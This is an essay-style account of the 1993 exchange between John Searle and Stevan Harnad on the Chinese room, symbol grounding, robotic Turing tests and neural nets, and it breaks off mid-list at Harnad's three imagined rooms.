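# Searle's "The Failures of Computationalism" (1993) and the dispute over symbol grounding

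## The Chinese room and Harnad's proposal to ground symbols

*The Failures of Computationalism* (1993), by John Searle, is a short essay on whether a computer could have a mind simply by running the right program. Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it as a comment on *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets* (1993), by the psychologist Stevan Harnad. Both men rejected computationalism, the thesis that thinking is nothing but running the right program (Searle calls it Strong AI). Harnad held that the argument against a computer having a mind would not apply to a robot whose symbols were connected to the world through its senses, but Searle held that the senses would make no difference.

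The exchange appeared in volume 2, number 1 of *Think* (1993), a journal of the Institute for Language Technology and Artificial Intelligence at Tilburg University. The guest editors, David Powers and Peter Flach, wanted to cover a dispute among AI researchers over whether machines should learn by manipulating explicit symbols or, as "connectionists" proposed, by adjusting the connections in neural networks. Powers and Flach explain in *Special section on 'Symbolism versus Connectionism'* that they asked for position papers and commentaries, hoping to keep some of the liveliness of a real debate. They received one position paper, Harnad's, and thirteen commentaries, and Harnad answered each commentary. The format came from *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal Harnad had founded, where Searle had first published his Chinese room argument in 1980. About half of the commentaries were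 as much about that argument as about neural networks.

Harnad came to side with Searle despite early doubts. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) recalls that Searle's 1980 manuscript did not impress him when he received it as editor. In the late 1980s he joined an internet discussion group, intending to settle the matter with his own critique, but found the group's objections to Searle so bad that he spent all his time rebutting them. When he begged Searle to recognise that they were adversaries, Searle replied that Harnad agreed with him on the essential point.

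### What counts as computation

The argument works only against computation in a narrow sense. For Harnad, computation is the manipulation of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules, as done by a digital computer or its mathematical idealisation, the Turing machine. The rules depend only on the symbols' shapes, which are arbitrary, just as the word "cat" does not look like a cat. Computation is also implementation independent. If a system has a property purely because it runs a program, every other system running that program has it too, however different the hardware. Finally, the symbols can be interpreted systematically, so that someone can read all of them, and all their combinations, consistently as numbers, sentences or chess moves. Syntax is the rule-governed handling of symbols by shape, and semantics is what the symbols mean.

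According to Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, a thermostat is not a symbol system, because the rules of a symbol system must themselves be strings of symbols. The thermostat behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule is not written down anywhere inside it. The condition of systematic interpretation is harder to meet than it sounds. In elementary logic one can swap "and" and "or" throughout and still get a coherent reading, but Harnad (1992), in *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition*, points out that very few such swaps work. Analog devices also fall outside the definition, because differential equations describe their activity better than rules for symbols do, and Harnad's own proposal depends on this exclusion.

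Implementation independence had made computationalism attractive. People have always found it hard to see how a mental state could be just a physical state. If mental states are like software, the puzzle seems to go away, because the program needs some hardware to run on, but nobody should expect to find the mind in the details of the hardware.

### The Chinese room

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (*Scientific American*, January 1990), Searle begins by separating two questions. The first is whether a machine can think. He says yes, since human beings are biological machines and they think. The second, which the Chinese room addresses, is whether a machine could think just by virtue of running a program.

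Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with baskets full of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. The rules identify the symbols only by shape and tell him how to combine them. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the rules to hand others back. He doesn't know that the people outside are asking questions, or that the rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. When someone asks for his favourite colour, for example, he hands back symbols that mean it is blue. He passes the Turing test, in which a machine must converse in writing so well that nobody can tell it from a person, but he doesn't understand any of the conversation. Since the rule book is the program and Searle is the computer, he concludes that no other computer could understand Chinese merely by running that program either.

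He then sets the argument out formally:

1. Computer programs are formal: they consist of syntax.
2. Human minds have mental contents: they have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle uses the Chinese room to support his third premise, although he also says that the premise is at one level true by definition. In a further story, he gets bored in the room and reads the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. He says the symbols have no meaning of their own and that there is no limit to the meanings people could assign them. That second claim is too strong if Harnad is right about how few coherent readings a symbol system allows, but Searle does not need it. Even if the symbols could be read coherently only as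 Chinese, reading them that way would still take someone who knew Chinese, and the man in the room does not.

Searle concludes that running a program is not what would make a thing think. This is a narrower claim than many of his readers supposed. He does not claim that computers cannot think, and he calls the question of whether only brains can think "up for grabs".

### Why Harnad accepts the argument

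Searle thought his third premise obvious. Harnad did not, and in his reply to Searle he says that computationalism had been worth a try. Searle's argument persuades him because of how it deals with the other-minds problem, which is that nobody can directly observe whether another being has a mind. Harnad says that a person could therefore attribute a mind even to a stone, and only the stone could know otherwise. So finding it absurd that a computer could understand Chinese does not show that it doesn't.

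The computationalist, however, claims more specifically that the computer understands solely because of its program. By implementation independence, anything else that runs the same program must also understand. Searle can run the program himself, and only he can say whether he understands as a result. He does not, so the program alone does not produce understanding, in him or in the computer. Harnad calls this argument "Searle's Periscope" because it offers the only way past a barrier that normally prevents anyone from telling whether another system understands. A defender of the computer may still say that it understands thanks to some special property of silicon. That could be true, but then the program alone would not be what produces understanding, and computationalism would still be false.

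The argument requires Searle to be the entire system, but in the room he is only part of it. The most popular objection, the Systems Reply, is therefore that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole made up of man, rule book and baskets does. Searle answers with a revised version of the story, which Harnad considers the one that counts. In this version, Searle memorises the rules and the contents of the baskets, does everything in his head, and leaves the room. He now contains the entire system, and he still does not understand Chinese.

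Harnad acknowledges that Searle's testimony settles the matter only if understanding is a conscious state whose absence a person would notice. He calls the argument a very plausible prediction rather than a proof, because someone could insist that memorising all those symbols had created a second, Chinese-speaking mind in Searle's head. He also thinks the argument establishes less than Searle believed. In his view, it shows that thinking cannot be *only* computation, but computation might still be part of it, which leaves room for a mixed system.

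### The dictionary and the zebra

Harnad argues that the symbols in the room have no connection to what they stand for, and he illustrates this with a dictionary. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Each meaningless string you looked up would lead only to more meaningless strings. Learning the language might just be possible, because codebreakers manage something similar by relying on a language they already have and on what they know of the world. But Harnad thinks you could not learn Chinese this way as a *first* language, and adding the whole of Chinese literature to the dictionary would not help.

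A computer with nothing but symbols is in that second position. Its symbols have derived meaning, like the words in a book, because readers supply the meaning. Thoughts have intrinsic meaning, since they mean something to whoever thinks them. The meanings in our heads cannot all come from another reader, because that reader's meanings would need a reader too, and so on without end. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could come to mean something to the system itself, without an outside interpreter.

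Defenders of symbolic AI were quick to answer that the computer could be connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad objects that finding the right way is most of what a theory of thinking has to do. He remarks that if every dictionary entry came properly connected to the world, we would hardly need the definitions. In his own model, he tries to explain the connection from the bottom up, using a hybrid of analog processes, neural nets and symbols.

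Harnad's proposal begins with the senses. A horse casts a shape on the retina, its sensory projection, and the system keeps an analog copy of that shape. The system can tell things apart by laying one copy over another and registering how badly they fit. Recognising a horse *as* a horse takes more, because horses cast endlessly many shapes, and these blend into the shapes of mules and donkeys. The system must therefore reduce the copies to the category's invariant features, those that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad proposes using a neural net for this, which receives the copies with feedback about the correct name and adjusts its connections until it sorts them correctly. The category then gets an arbitrary name, "horse".

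So far the name means very little. A device that emits "horse" whenever a horse is present has not stated that this is a horse, because it has nothing corresponding to "this" or "is". Meaning of the kind that sentences have requires names to combine, and here Harnad gives the example for which the proposal is best known. Let the system have learned "horse" from its encounters with horses, and "stripes" in the same way. Then give it the string

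"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

The robot has never seen a zebra, but it can detect horses and stripes, so it can name the first zebra it sees without further training. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad used the same definition of "zebra", written in Chinese characters, to illustrate the hopeless dictionary. The only thing the robot has that the dictionary reader lacks is a way to pick out horses and stripes.

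Syntax limits how symbols in such a system may combine, as in any program, but so do the features by which the system recognises the objects. Harnad proposes that some categories must be ground-level, not that "horse" really is one. The system also needs a source for the "&", and he thinks that words such as "and", "or" and "all" would probably have to be innate.

Harnad himself raises an old objection to building meaning out of sense experience. A horse with painted stripes looks like a zebra but isn't one, and good things have no look in common. He replies that categories are provisional, and that a system that mistakes a painted horse for a zebra can revise the features it uses. He thinks abstract words get their meaning through long chains of definitions that start from the senses. His example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horned horse that vanishes without trace whenever anyone looks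 at it or points an instrument at it. No one could ever verify that one existed, but the phrase is meaningful to anyone who understands "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in its definition. He offers no such chain for "goodness", saying only that if people sort things reliably, they must do so on some basis.

Harnad admitted that the evidence was thin, calling it "the bare beginnings". It came from a 1991 experiment by Harnad, Hanson and Lubin. They first trained small nets to reproduce each of eight "lines" of increasing length. Then they trained the nets to call the four shorter lines "short" and the four longer ones "long", and measured how far apart the nets' internal patterns for the lines were before and after this second training. The patterns had moved closer together for lines in the same category and farther apart for lines on opposite sides of the boundary. People show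 a similar effect with colours, where a step across the border between two colours looks bigger than an equal step within one.

That is a neat result about category learning, but it falls far short of grounding a word like "horse". The experimenters did the sensing themselves by giving the nets strings of digits, such as 11110000 for the fourth line, and no net combined two names into a description. Later work moved a little closer to the senses. In *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* (2000), Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad trained nets to name images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles projected onto a small artificial retina. In 1993 Harnad guessed that none of the existing candidates, including his own model, was likely to be the final answer.

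### The robot and the Buddha

A model of this kind needs a harder test than written conversation. In 1993 Harnad calls the written test TT and the harder one TTT, the Total Turing Test. In his later work he calls them T2 and T3, and a further test, T4, also covers the brain. To pass T3, a robot must be indistinguishable from a person both in conversation and in its physical interactions with the world. It must recognise, handle and describe the things its words refer to, and its words and actions must be consistent with each other, for a lifetime if necessary.

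Harnad runs Searle's experiment again on a robot that passes T3. The robot stands before a statue of the Buddha, and the question is whether it really sees the statue or only behaves in a way that others can interpret as seeing. The robot must have an optical transducer, a device that turns light into another form of energy, as a camera sensor does. Searle must do everything the robot does and then report that he sees nothing.

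Searle can try to do the robot's work in two ways. He can sit inside and work on what the transducer sends him. He then doesn't see the Buddha statue, but he is only part of the robot, so his report doesn't show that the whole robot sees nothing. Harnad says the Systems Reply would be correct in this case. Or Searle can do the transducer's work too, by looking at the statue with his own eyes. He is then the whole system, and he sees the statue. Either way, he cannot truthfully say what he said about Chinese, that he was the whole system and understood nothing.

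The periscope fails because transduction is not implementation independent. A computer can simulate an eye in every detail, but no light enters the simulation, so it cannot respond to a real statue with a word or a movement. Harnad takes this as a principled reason to give transducers a special status, and nobody had offered such a reason for silicon. He adds that most of the brain is used for sensing and moving, or for analog extensions of them, and that very little would remain without those parts.

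This is a sound defence against Searle's original argument, but it defends less than it may appear to. Harnad has changed the question from understanding to seeing, which helps him because a man with working eyes cannot look at a statue without seeing it, but can stare at a Chinese character all day without understanding it. If Searle looked at a statue of the Buddha while manipulating symbols by the rule book, he might see the statue and still not know which symbol meant "Buddha". To close that gap, Harnad needs the part of his model in which a learned category connects the name to the sight. In his reply to Searle, Harnad grants that even a robot with the whole model in place might have no mind, since no test of this kind can guarantee one. Searle concluded that the robot has no more means of getting from syntax to semantics than the room had.

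## Searle's argument that sensors only supply more symbols

Two versions of Searle's comment on Harnad are online, and he argues against the robot differently in each. In the archived web edition of the issue, he imagines working inside a robot's head and then lending the robot his own eyes. In the version on Harnad's website, which bears the printed page numbers 68–73, he uses neither case and instead sets out eight numbered theses about the science of the mind and adds an example about cocaine. Both versions include his objection to the Systems Reply and much of the same discussion of neural nets.

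It is uncertain which version *Think* printed. The page numbers suggest it was the eight theses, and so does Harnad's reply, *Harnad responds*, which accompanies both versions in almost the same words. Harnad answers the cocaine example and the charge that he was doing "speculative neurophysiology", neither of which appears in the robot version, and he never mentions the borrowed eyes. On the other hand, the web edition came from the journal's own institute in Tilburg. *Searle's Chinese-Room Argument*, a reading list by the computer scientist William Rapaport for his students, gives Searle's pages as 68–71, which would fit either text. The online journal *Psycoloquy* seems to have reissued the debate in 2001, since the abstract of one commentary, MacLennan's *Grounding analog computers*, cites Harnad's paper with that date, but it is unclear whether the reissue included both of Searle's texts.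 Harnad was probably not evading the point about the eyes, because he seems to have been answering a text that did not contain it.

### A man in the robot's head

In the robot version, Searle describes a very large robot with a Chinese room inside its skull, where he takes over from the computer that runs the robot. Devices in the robot turn light into Chinese symbols and pass them to him. He applies his rules and sends back other symbols, which another device turns into speech. The robot says in Chinese that it has just seen a big fat Buddha. Searle says that neither he nor the robot saw anything. He concludes that a system can have any number of transducers and pass T3 "until the sun goes down" without any guarantee of experience or understanding.

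Searle had used nearly the same story in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to answer the Robot Reply, the suggestion that a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. He first pointed out that this suggestion already abandons computationalism, because it adds causal relations with the outside world to the program. Then he imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to work on but still doesn't know what they mean.

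Searle's 1980 argument was that the man in the robot does not understand. In 1993 he argues instead that the man does not see, following Harnad, who had changed the question to seeing. But the man's failure to see is poor evidence about the robot, because anyone shut in a windowless room inside its head would fail to see what was in front of its eyes, whether or not the robot saw it. Harnad had already granted that the man would not see, and had said that this proves nothing because the man is only part of the robot. Searle adds that the robot saw nothing either, but he asserts this when he needs to show it.

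Searle's robot is also not quite the one Harnad proposed, because its devices turn light directly into Chinese symbols, without the analog copies and the neural net of Harnad's model. But Harnad cannot dismiss the case for that reason alone. He had said that experiment would have to decide how much of a successful robot was analog, and that he would not mind if ordinary symbol manipulation performed the function of the nets. He therefore has to allow that a robot with only a digital computer behind its cameras might pass T3. Searle could do everything such a robot does, except what the cameras do.

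### Searle lends the robot his eyes

Searle's next case removes that exception. Harnad had assumed that Searle could do the transducer's work only by looking at the statue, and so seeing it. Searle now supposes that damage to his visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, has left him totally blind. His retinas' light-sensitive cells still work perfectly, and the robot uses them as its transducers. He would then do both the transducing and the symbol manipulation, yet he would be "blindly producing the input output functions of vision without seeing anything".

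This refutes Harnad's argument as he had stated it, because it lets Searle do the transducer's work without seeing. Searle might not be the whole robot, however, since a blind man cannot read Chinese characters. Something else would have to collect the signals from his retinas and deliver them to him in another form, perhaps as taps on the hand. But Searle could avoid this problem by supposing that he feels each signal directly. He would then be the entire system, and he still would not see the Buddha. Harnad could hardly answer that a second mind in Searle's head was seeing it, since he found that idea far-fetched when others used it to argue that the Chinese room understands Chinese. He could credit the robot's camera with some power that human receptors lack, but that would be as arbitrary as crediting silicon with one.

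Nobody disputed that receptors alone are not enough for sight. If the repair works, the case shows that receptors *together with a program* are not enough either, so any robot that is purely digital behind its sensors would be open to Searle's argument after all.

Searle's argument does not show the same for a robot built on Harnad's own model. In his reply, Harnad again points to the brain's "multiple internal analog projections" of sensory input, and damage to the visual cortex destroys some of these. The blind Searle has receptors at one end and rules at the other, without the analog stages in between, so a robot with those stages would be doing something he was not. To use this defence, however, Harnad would have to say that analog processing beyond the sensors is *necessary* for sight, which he had left open.

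Searle expected the reply that he was still not the whole system, and he warned that the thesis then "threatens to become trivial". Any system identical with him has a mind, he says, because it has his neurobiology, so T3 and computation no longer matter. But Searle misunderstands Harnad's requirement. Harnad requires Searle to do everything the robot does, but the robot need not be identical with Searle. A robot with analog stages made of wire and glass would be nothing like a copy of Searle's brain, and the claim that it could see would be far from trivial.

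A better complaint is that if Searle can take over the analog stages only by using his own working visual system, nobody can ever perform the experiment that would show the robot to be blind. Nobody could then refute the claim that the robot sees, but that is no reason to believe it. In the version with the eight theses, Searle makes much the same point when he says that perhaps the Chinese room does not refute T3, "but who cares?" He calls Harnad's choice of transduction ad hoc. He thinks Harnad chose it only because, unlike a program, it cannot be realised in just any medium, and did not ask how the brain produces a mind.

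Harnad has independent reasons for requiring transducers, based on the make-up of the brain and the inability of a simulated eye to respond to a real statue. These are good reasons to think that a robot needs transducers to *do* what people do, but they do not show that transducers help to produce an experience of seeing. Although largely sympathetic to Harnad, Boyle (1993) also doubted, in *Transduction and Degree of Grounding*, that transduction as such could settle whether a system might have a mind.

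### Is the output of a sensor just more syntax?

Both of Searle's cases rest on the principle that "syntax that is the output of transducers is still just syntax." A symbol from a camera has a shape and falls under rules, just like one passed through a slot in the wall. He thinks syntax is plainly not enough for semantics, and he asks whether anyone actually denies this, "I mean straight out".

Harnad answers that it was never obvious. Searle can't imagine how a robot could think, but Harnad says he can't imagine how a lump of neurons could either, and neurons evidently do. He bets that any candidate for producing meaning will look just as hopeless once it is clear enough to examine. This is a fair warning against relying on intuition, and it applies to Searle's confidence that the robot saw nothing, but not to the memorised version of the Chinese room, on which Harnad himself relies.

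Harnad's other answer is that a sensor supplies more than symbols. Syntax consists of formal relations among symbols. When a robot's symbol for "Buddha" depends on light from a statue, and leads the robot to walk up to the statue and touch it, the relation is between a symbol and an object. People can interpret an ordinary computer's symbols as being about statues, but the robot also acts in full agreement with that interpretation. Harnad is right that this is not syntax. But the man in the skull receives only the symbol and has no access to its relation to the object. Searle's principle fails only if that relation affects what the symbol means to the robot, and Harnad does not claim to have proved that it does.

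The computer scientist Rapaport took up Searle's challenge in *How to Pass a Turing Test* (2000), where he argues that syntax is sufficient for semantics. He defines semantics as the study of relations between two sets of things, such as words and what they stand for, and syntax as the study of relations within a single set. In his account, a mind cannot directly access objects and must use internal representatives of them. Once these representatives belong to the same system as the words, the relations between the two are relations within one set, which makes them syntactic. In his view, these relations still provide the words with a semantics.

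In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, Rapaport (2007) responds to Searle's complaint that a robot's sensors supply only more symbols. He argues that more symbols must be enough, because they are all that any thinking creature gets. He illustrates this with Stanislas Dehaene's proposal that people represent numbers with a code of spoken words, a code of Arabic numerals and a mental number line. The line gives the words and numerals an interpretation, although all three are patterns in the same kind of neurons.

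Searle's principle needs further support to meet this objection. The optic nerve also delivers only signals, and a nerve impulse by itself has no more to do with the Buddha than a Chinese character has. If people can get meaning from such signals, the fact that a robot's cameras send signals does not show that the robot cannot. But Rapaport reaches his conclusion by calling everything in the head a symbol. Harnad uses the word for things whose shapes are arbitrary, which excludes a number line, because larger numbers lie farther along it. The example therefore fits Harnad's mixture of analog processes and symbols at least as well as it fits pure symbol manipulation. Searle's different reply is that neurons produce understanding through what they cause, not through the formal pattern of their firing. He then needs a separate argument that a robot's parts could not cause the same thing.

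### The quarrel over the Systems Reply

Searle thinks his deepest disagreement with Harnad is over Harnad's remark that the Systems Reply would be correct whenever Searle was only part of the system. He complains that Harnad never explains how it could be correct. Searle repeats his 1980 objection that if the man in the room has no way to get from syntax to semantics, neither does the room, because it contains nothing else that could do what a Chinese speaker's brain does. He says the same is true of the robot.

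Searle argues that anyone defending the Systems Reply must show how the system gets from the syntax to the semantics. To do that, they must show how it has the relevant causal powers of the brain, his term for whatever brains do to produce minds. Until they do, he says, the Systems Reply is "just hand waving".

Searle and Harnad are arguing about different claims. Harnad means that when Searle is only part of a system, his ignorance is no evidence about whether the whole system understands. This is enough to block an argument from Searle's ignorance, so Harnad does not need to explain how the system could understand. Searle takes him to be saying that the system *does* understand, which would require an explanation. Harnad invited the misunderstanding by writing "correct" when he needed only to say that Searle had not ruled out the possibility.

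The step from the room to the robot is also weaker than Searle makes it sound. The memorised version of the story works because the man can hold in his memory everything that the baskets and the rule book provide. He cannot memorise a camera's response to light, so the robot has something that the man in its skull lacks. Searle can answer that it is not the right thing, but he is then relying entirely on his second condition, which nobody could apply in 1993 without knowing which of the brain's powers were relevant.

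Searle tries to explain why people find the Systems Reply attractive. A glass of water is liquid although no single molecule in it is. Similarly, he says, neurons cause a brain to be conscious although no single neuron is, so it is natural to ask why a computer could not understand even if none of its parts did. Rapaport reasons this way when he says that nobody expects a computer's processor to understand what it is doing, and that Searle's ignorance in the room therefore need not stop the whole system from understanding.

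Searle thinks the comparison with water fails because molecules *cause* water to be liquid, whereas computationalists hold that the right program *constitutes* thinking. He adds that the symbols in a running program have no causal powers beyond those of the hardware, and that computational models lack "by definition" the causal relations that produce higher-level properties in water and brains.

Harnad corrects Searle on this last point. He points out that a machine's hardware is causally connected to the software it runs, but the physical details don't matter to the computation, and the connection is the wrong kind to produce a mind. Harnad suspects this is what Searle meant, and it probably is. This claim is also easier to defend, because it rests on implementation independence.

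The contrast between causing and constituting is less convincing. One could equally say that for water to be liquid *is* for its molecules to slide past one another in a certain way. The molecules would then constitute the liquidity, and the glass of water would still have a property that none of them had. Searle needs some other reason to deny that a program could constitute a mind in the same way. The memorised version of the Chinese room gives him one, because it leaves no larger system that could have the understanding. Searle has no corresponding case for the robot with analog stages.

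### Grounding and meaning

Searle describes Harnad as trying to save computationalism from the Chinese room argument by finding a version that the argument cannot refute. Harnad rejects this description. He says his programme is not committed to computationalism, and he would be content if processes other than symbol manipulation accounted for most of cognition. He expects something symbolic to underlie language, but he is not sure that a symbol system still counts as one in the formal sense once its connections to the senses also constrain what the symbols do.

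By the definition Searle and Harnad both accept, Harnad is right, because he holds that no program is enough without real transducers. Computation may still be part of thinking, and Harnad said in 2001 that the Systems Reply is right to that extent.

Searle's more damaging objection concerns the word "grounding". He says that the science of the mind has to explain the actual contents of people's thoughts. If "grounding" just means content, he argues, Harnad doesn't need the term, and if it means something else, it is irrelevant.

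Harnad cannot accept the first alternative, because he thinks there is only one kind of meaning. When he thinks that the cat is on the mat, there is something it is like for him to think it, and he says the meaning of the thought derives *entirely* from this subjective quality. A robot could be connected to cats and mats in every way he describes without there being anything it is like to be that robot. He therefore asks whether a state could be more than something others can interpret but less than a thought in a conscious mind, a question he calls empirically and logically undecidable. He also leaves open whether grounding might give symbols only a stronger form of derived meaning.

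Grounding could be necessary for meaning without being the whole of it, as oxygen is necessary for fire. Searle's dilemma leaves out this position, which Harnad came to hold. Someone who could never pick out a horse, directly or through a chain of definitions, would arguably not know what "horse" means, whatever it felt like to say the word.

The concession is still large, because if a fully grounded robot might have only derived meaning, grounding its symbols might not solve the symbol grounding problem as Harnad first posed it. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, a conference paper from the same year, Harnad (1993) says that grounding "does not equal meaning". His remaining proposal is about how a robot could connect its words to things well enough to pass T3, which is a question for experiment.

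In a later encyclopedia article on the symbol grounding problem, Harnad (2003) links the problem of meaning to that of consciousness and treats grounding as necessary for meaning but perhaps not sufficient. Elsewhere he observes that cognitive science had concentrated on how mental states can be *about* things because this looked easier to explain than how they feel, and he argues that explaining the two is a single problem.

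This brings Harnad close to Searle, who says in the eight theses that all mental processes are either conscious or potentially conscious. Harnad is if anything stricter, since he remarks that his account is bad news for "unconscious thoughts". Both therefore think that a grounded robot would need consciousness to mean what it says. Searle is confident that its sensors and program would not make it conscious, while Harnad thinks that nobody outside the robot could know.

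## Brains, behaviour and neural nets: what would be enough for a mind

Because of his view of what makes people conscious, Searle is confident that sensors and a program would not make a robot conscious. In his *Scientific American* article, he adds a fourth premise, that brains cause minds, to the three he had used against Strong AI. In his example, a small molecule called angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and the person feels thirsty. He thinks every mental event has a cause of this kind, including thoughts about mathematical theorems.

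Searle infers that anything else capable of causing a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain, though not necessarily the same material. Similarly, an aeroplane doesn't need feathers, but it must share birds' power to overcome gravity. In the web edition of his 1993 comment, he sees no logical impossibility in a mind made of silicon chips or even beer cans, but he expects biochemistry to limit the options about as much as it does for digestion.

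A simulation would not have these powers. A program can model the burning of petrol in every detail without moving a car, and nobody can digest a pizza by running a model of a stomach. A computationalist could reply that thinking is more like arithmetic than digestion, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers really does add them. Searle needs the Chinese room argument to answer this, because only people who already doubt that thinking is computation will find the stomach example persuasive.

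Searle himself calls the requirement about causal powers trivial. It means that whatever produces a mind must have the power to do so, and it rules out no particular machine until someone discovers which features of neurons produce a mind.

### Knowing of a mind and having one

Searle's main objection to T3 is that, like T2, it confuses epistemology with ontology, or how we know that something has a mind with what having a mind is. We usually find out that people understand Chinese by observing what they do. Computationalists went on to suppose that understanding consists in the right behaviour produced by the right program. T3 adds bodily behaviour, but Searle thinks behaviour of any kind is only evidence of a mind. Borrowing a comparison from Noam Chomsky, he says that treating cognitive science as the study of intelligent behaviour is like treating physics as the science of meter readings.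 He adds that nobody thinks an electric engine and a petrol engine must have the same internal states just because they produce the same power.

In 1990 Searle had used the same engines to make a different point. He said that an electric engine needs a power output equivalent to a petrol engine's to move a car as fast, but that its mechanism may differ. The two uses are consistent only because Searle thinks the brain's relevant output is consciousness. If that output were behaviour, a T3 robot would be like the electric car, with different parts doing the same job.

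Harnad denies confusing evidence for a mind with having one. No test guarantees a mind, he says, not even T4, which also compares the candidate with a human brain. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), he reads Turing's original proposal the same way, as a point about what we can know. Searle thinks cognitive science needs no test for minds because it starts from the fact that people have them and rocks do not, just as physics starts from the existence of the external world. Harnad agrees that doubting other people's minds is not very useful, but says the question is unavoidable for other species and machines.

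Harnad has the stronger argument in this exchange. It is easy to judge that people have minds and rocks don't, but a robot that passed T3 would be a harder case. Harnad offers T3 only as evidence of a mind, so Searle's charge is unfair. It would be fair if Harnad had said that having a mind consists in passing T3. Harnad still has to explain why behaviour that is good evidence of a mind in a person should be good evidence of one in a machine.

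### Which properties of the brain matter?

Searle also accuses Harnad of "speculative neurophysiology". He reads the proposal as a guess that analog transducers, nets and computation would together equal the causal powers of a brain, which he finds incredible. He thinks trying to build an artificial brain is probably a waste of time while so little is known about how brains work, because the builders would almost certainly concentrate on behaviour or something else irrelevant.

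Harnad points again to how much of the nervous system serves the senses and movement. He also denies that his proposal is neurophysiology, since he requires his model to match what people can do, not how their brains do it. He asks how Searle, who wants to duplicate only the *relevant* powers of the brain, proposes to identify them. In *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity* (1995), he adds that it would be too much to assume that every physical detail of the brain matters, down to its specific gravity.

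Harnad proposes T3 as the filter, meaning that researchers should try to build something that can do everything a person can do and learn from the attempt which properties it needs. His 2001 chapter on the Chinese room uses the example of an artificial duck. One could demand a duck that matched a real one in every respect, inside and out, or settle for one that did everything a duck does. The second duck would still need something like webbed feet to swim like a duck, but many other details of its structure could differ. *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker* (Harnad, 2000) also gives a practical reason to start with T3. We know roughly what people can do but comparatively little about the brain, and Harnad thought brain research had not yet helped anyone build a machine with human abilities.

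The duck example also shows the weakness of the filter. T3 would identify the brain properties relevant to behaviour, just as webbed feet are relevant to swimming. But Searle wants to know which properties produce consciousness. Harnad hopes they are the same ones, while Searle denies that they have to be.

T4 requires a candidate to match a person down to the molecules of the brain. Searle thinks such a match would be enough for a mind, since he says that a molecule-for-molecule copy of the net in his skull would duplicate a brain. He is therefore more confident in T4 than Harnad, who thinks that something could pass it and still lack a mind. But Searle doesn't require the match, since he allows that an artificial brain might not even contain carbon. Harnad's description of him as an advocate of T4 who "can't imagine settling for less" is therefore wrong if taken literally.

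The philosophers Flanagan and Polger, in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, consider a similar test and find it neither sufficient nor necessary. They think a creature could conceivably have brain states just like ours and no experience, although they note that anyone who identifies mental states with brain states will disagree. They also think it chauvinistic to insist on a human nervous system when artificial hearts and kidneys are possible. Searle could accept this second point, since he makes the same one with his example of feathers.

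Searle could look for an answer to Harnad's question in ordinary neuroscience. People can report when they feel thirsty, so researchers could block angiotensin II and ask whether the thirst goes away. Such experiments would separate relevant from irrelevant properties without building a robot. They would help less with an artificial brain. If an engineer replaced the molecule with an electrical signal that had the same effect on everything the brain did next, the experiments on people would not show whether thirst requires the molecule itself or only something in its role. Searle does not require T4, but he offers no way to confirm that anything less has succeeded.

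### The argument from evolution

Harnad has another reason to trust T3, which concerns zombies, beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. He says anyone who worries that a zombie might pass T3 must believe that zombies could have survived as well as our ancestors did, and that there are radically different ways to build a T3 robot, only some of which produce a mind. If the first belief were true, he asks, how could evolution have favoured conscious beings, since it is no more a "mind-reader" than we are? He thinks it more likely that anything able to pass T3 would have a mind.

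Harnad develops the argument in his 2000 paper, starting with pain. An animal with an injured leg benefits from resting it and from avoiding whatever caused the injury. If the same internal mechanism detected the damage and made the animal rest the leg and learn to avoid the danger, but the animal felt nothing, it would survive just as well. Harnad says the same of fear, attention and memory, and concludes that consciousness cannot have evolved for any advantage of its own. If mindless creatures could have done everything we do, it would be a remarkable coincidence that we are conscious. He finds it more plausible that no mindless mechanism could pass T3.

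This conclusion does not follow, even if he is right about pain. Human blood is red because haemoglobin is red. Natural selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, not because of its colour, yet it is no coincidence that everyone's blood is red, because everyone inherited haemoglobin. Horseshoe crabs carry oxygen with a different protein, and their blood is blue. Consciousness might come with nerve cells in the same way. We would then all be conscious, but a robot that did the same things without nerve cells might not be.

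To exclude this possibility, Harnad would need to show that there are very few ways to pass T3. In the same paper he allows that there may be several, just as there are several ways to detect light, and he says we cannot resolve whether all the robots that passed would have minds.

Flanagan and Polger also hold that intelligent behaviour does not require consciousness, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They examine several proposed benefits of consciousness and find none convincing. One is that it helps animals learn, but computers learn without it. They say that, as far as anyone knows, the laws of nature would have allowed intelligent zombies to evolve, and nobody can explain why we are not zombies. The argument from evolution may even count against T3. If natural selection cannot distinguish creatures with minds from those without because it acts only on what they do, T3 cannot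 either, because it too examines only what they do.

### Harnad's three rooms

A neural net has many simple units that send signals to one another. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection. Because neurons do something similar, some connectionists hoped that a net could have a mind even if a conventional program could not. Harnad pointed out that people used the word "net" for three different things.

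Most nets in the research literature were simulations, in which an ordinary computer calculated what each unit would do. A simulated net is just another program. A net can also serve as the hardware for a symbolic program, in which case it is as irrelevant as any other hardware because of implementation independence. The third kind is a physical net whose units operate in parallel and whose abilities might depend on that parallelism. Harnad thought that only this third kind could be a true alternative to symbol manipulation, and he preferred it for his own hybrid model because the nets in that model had to process analog input from the senses.

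To find out whether a net could understand Chinese, he imagined three rooms, each of which passes T2 in Chinese:

1. The first room contains a physical net.
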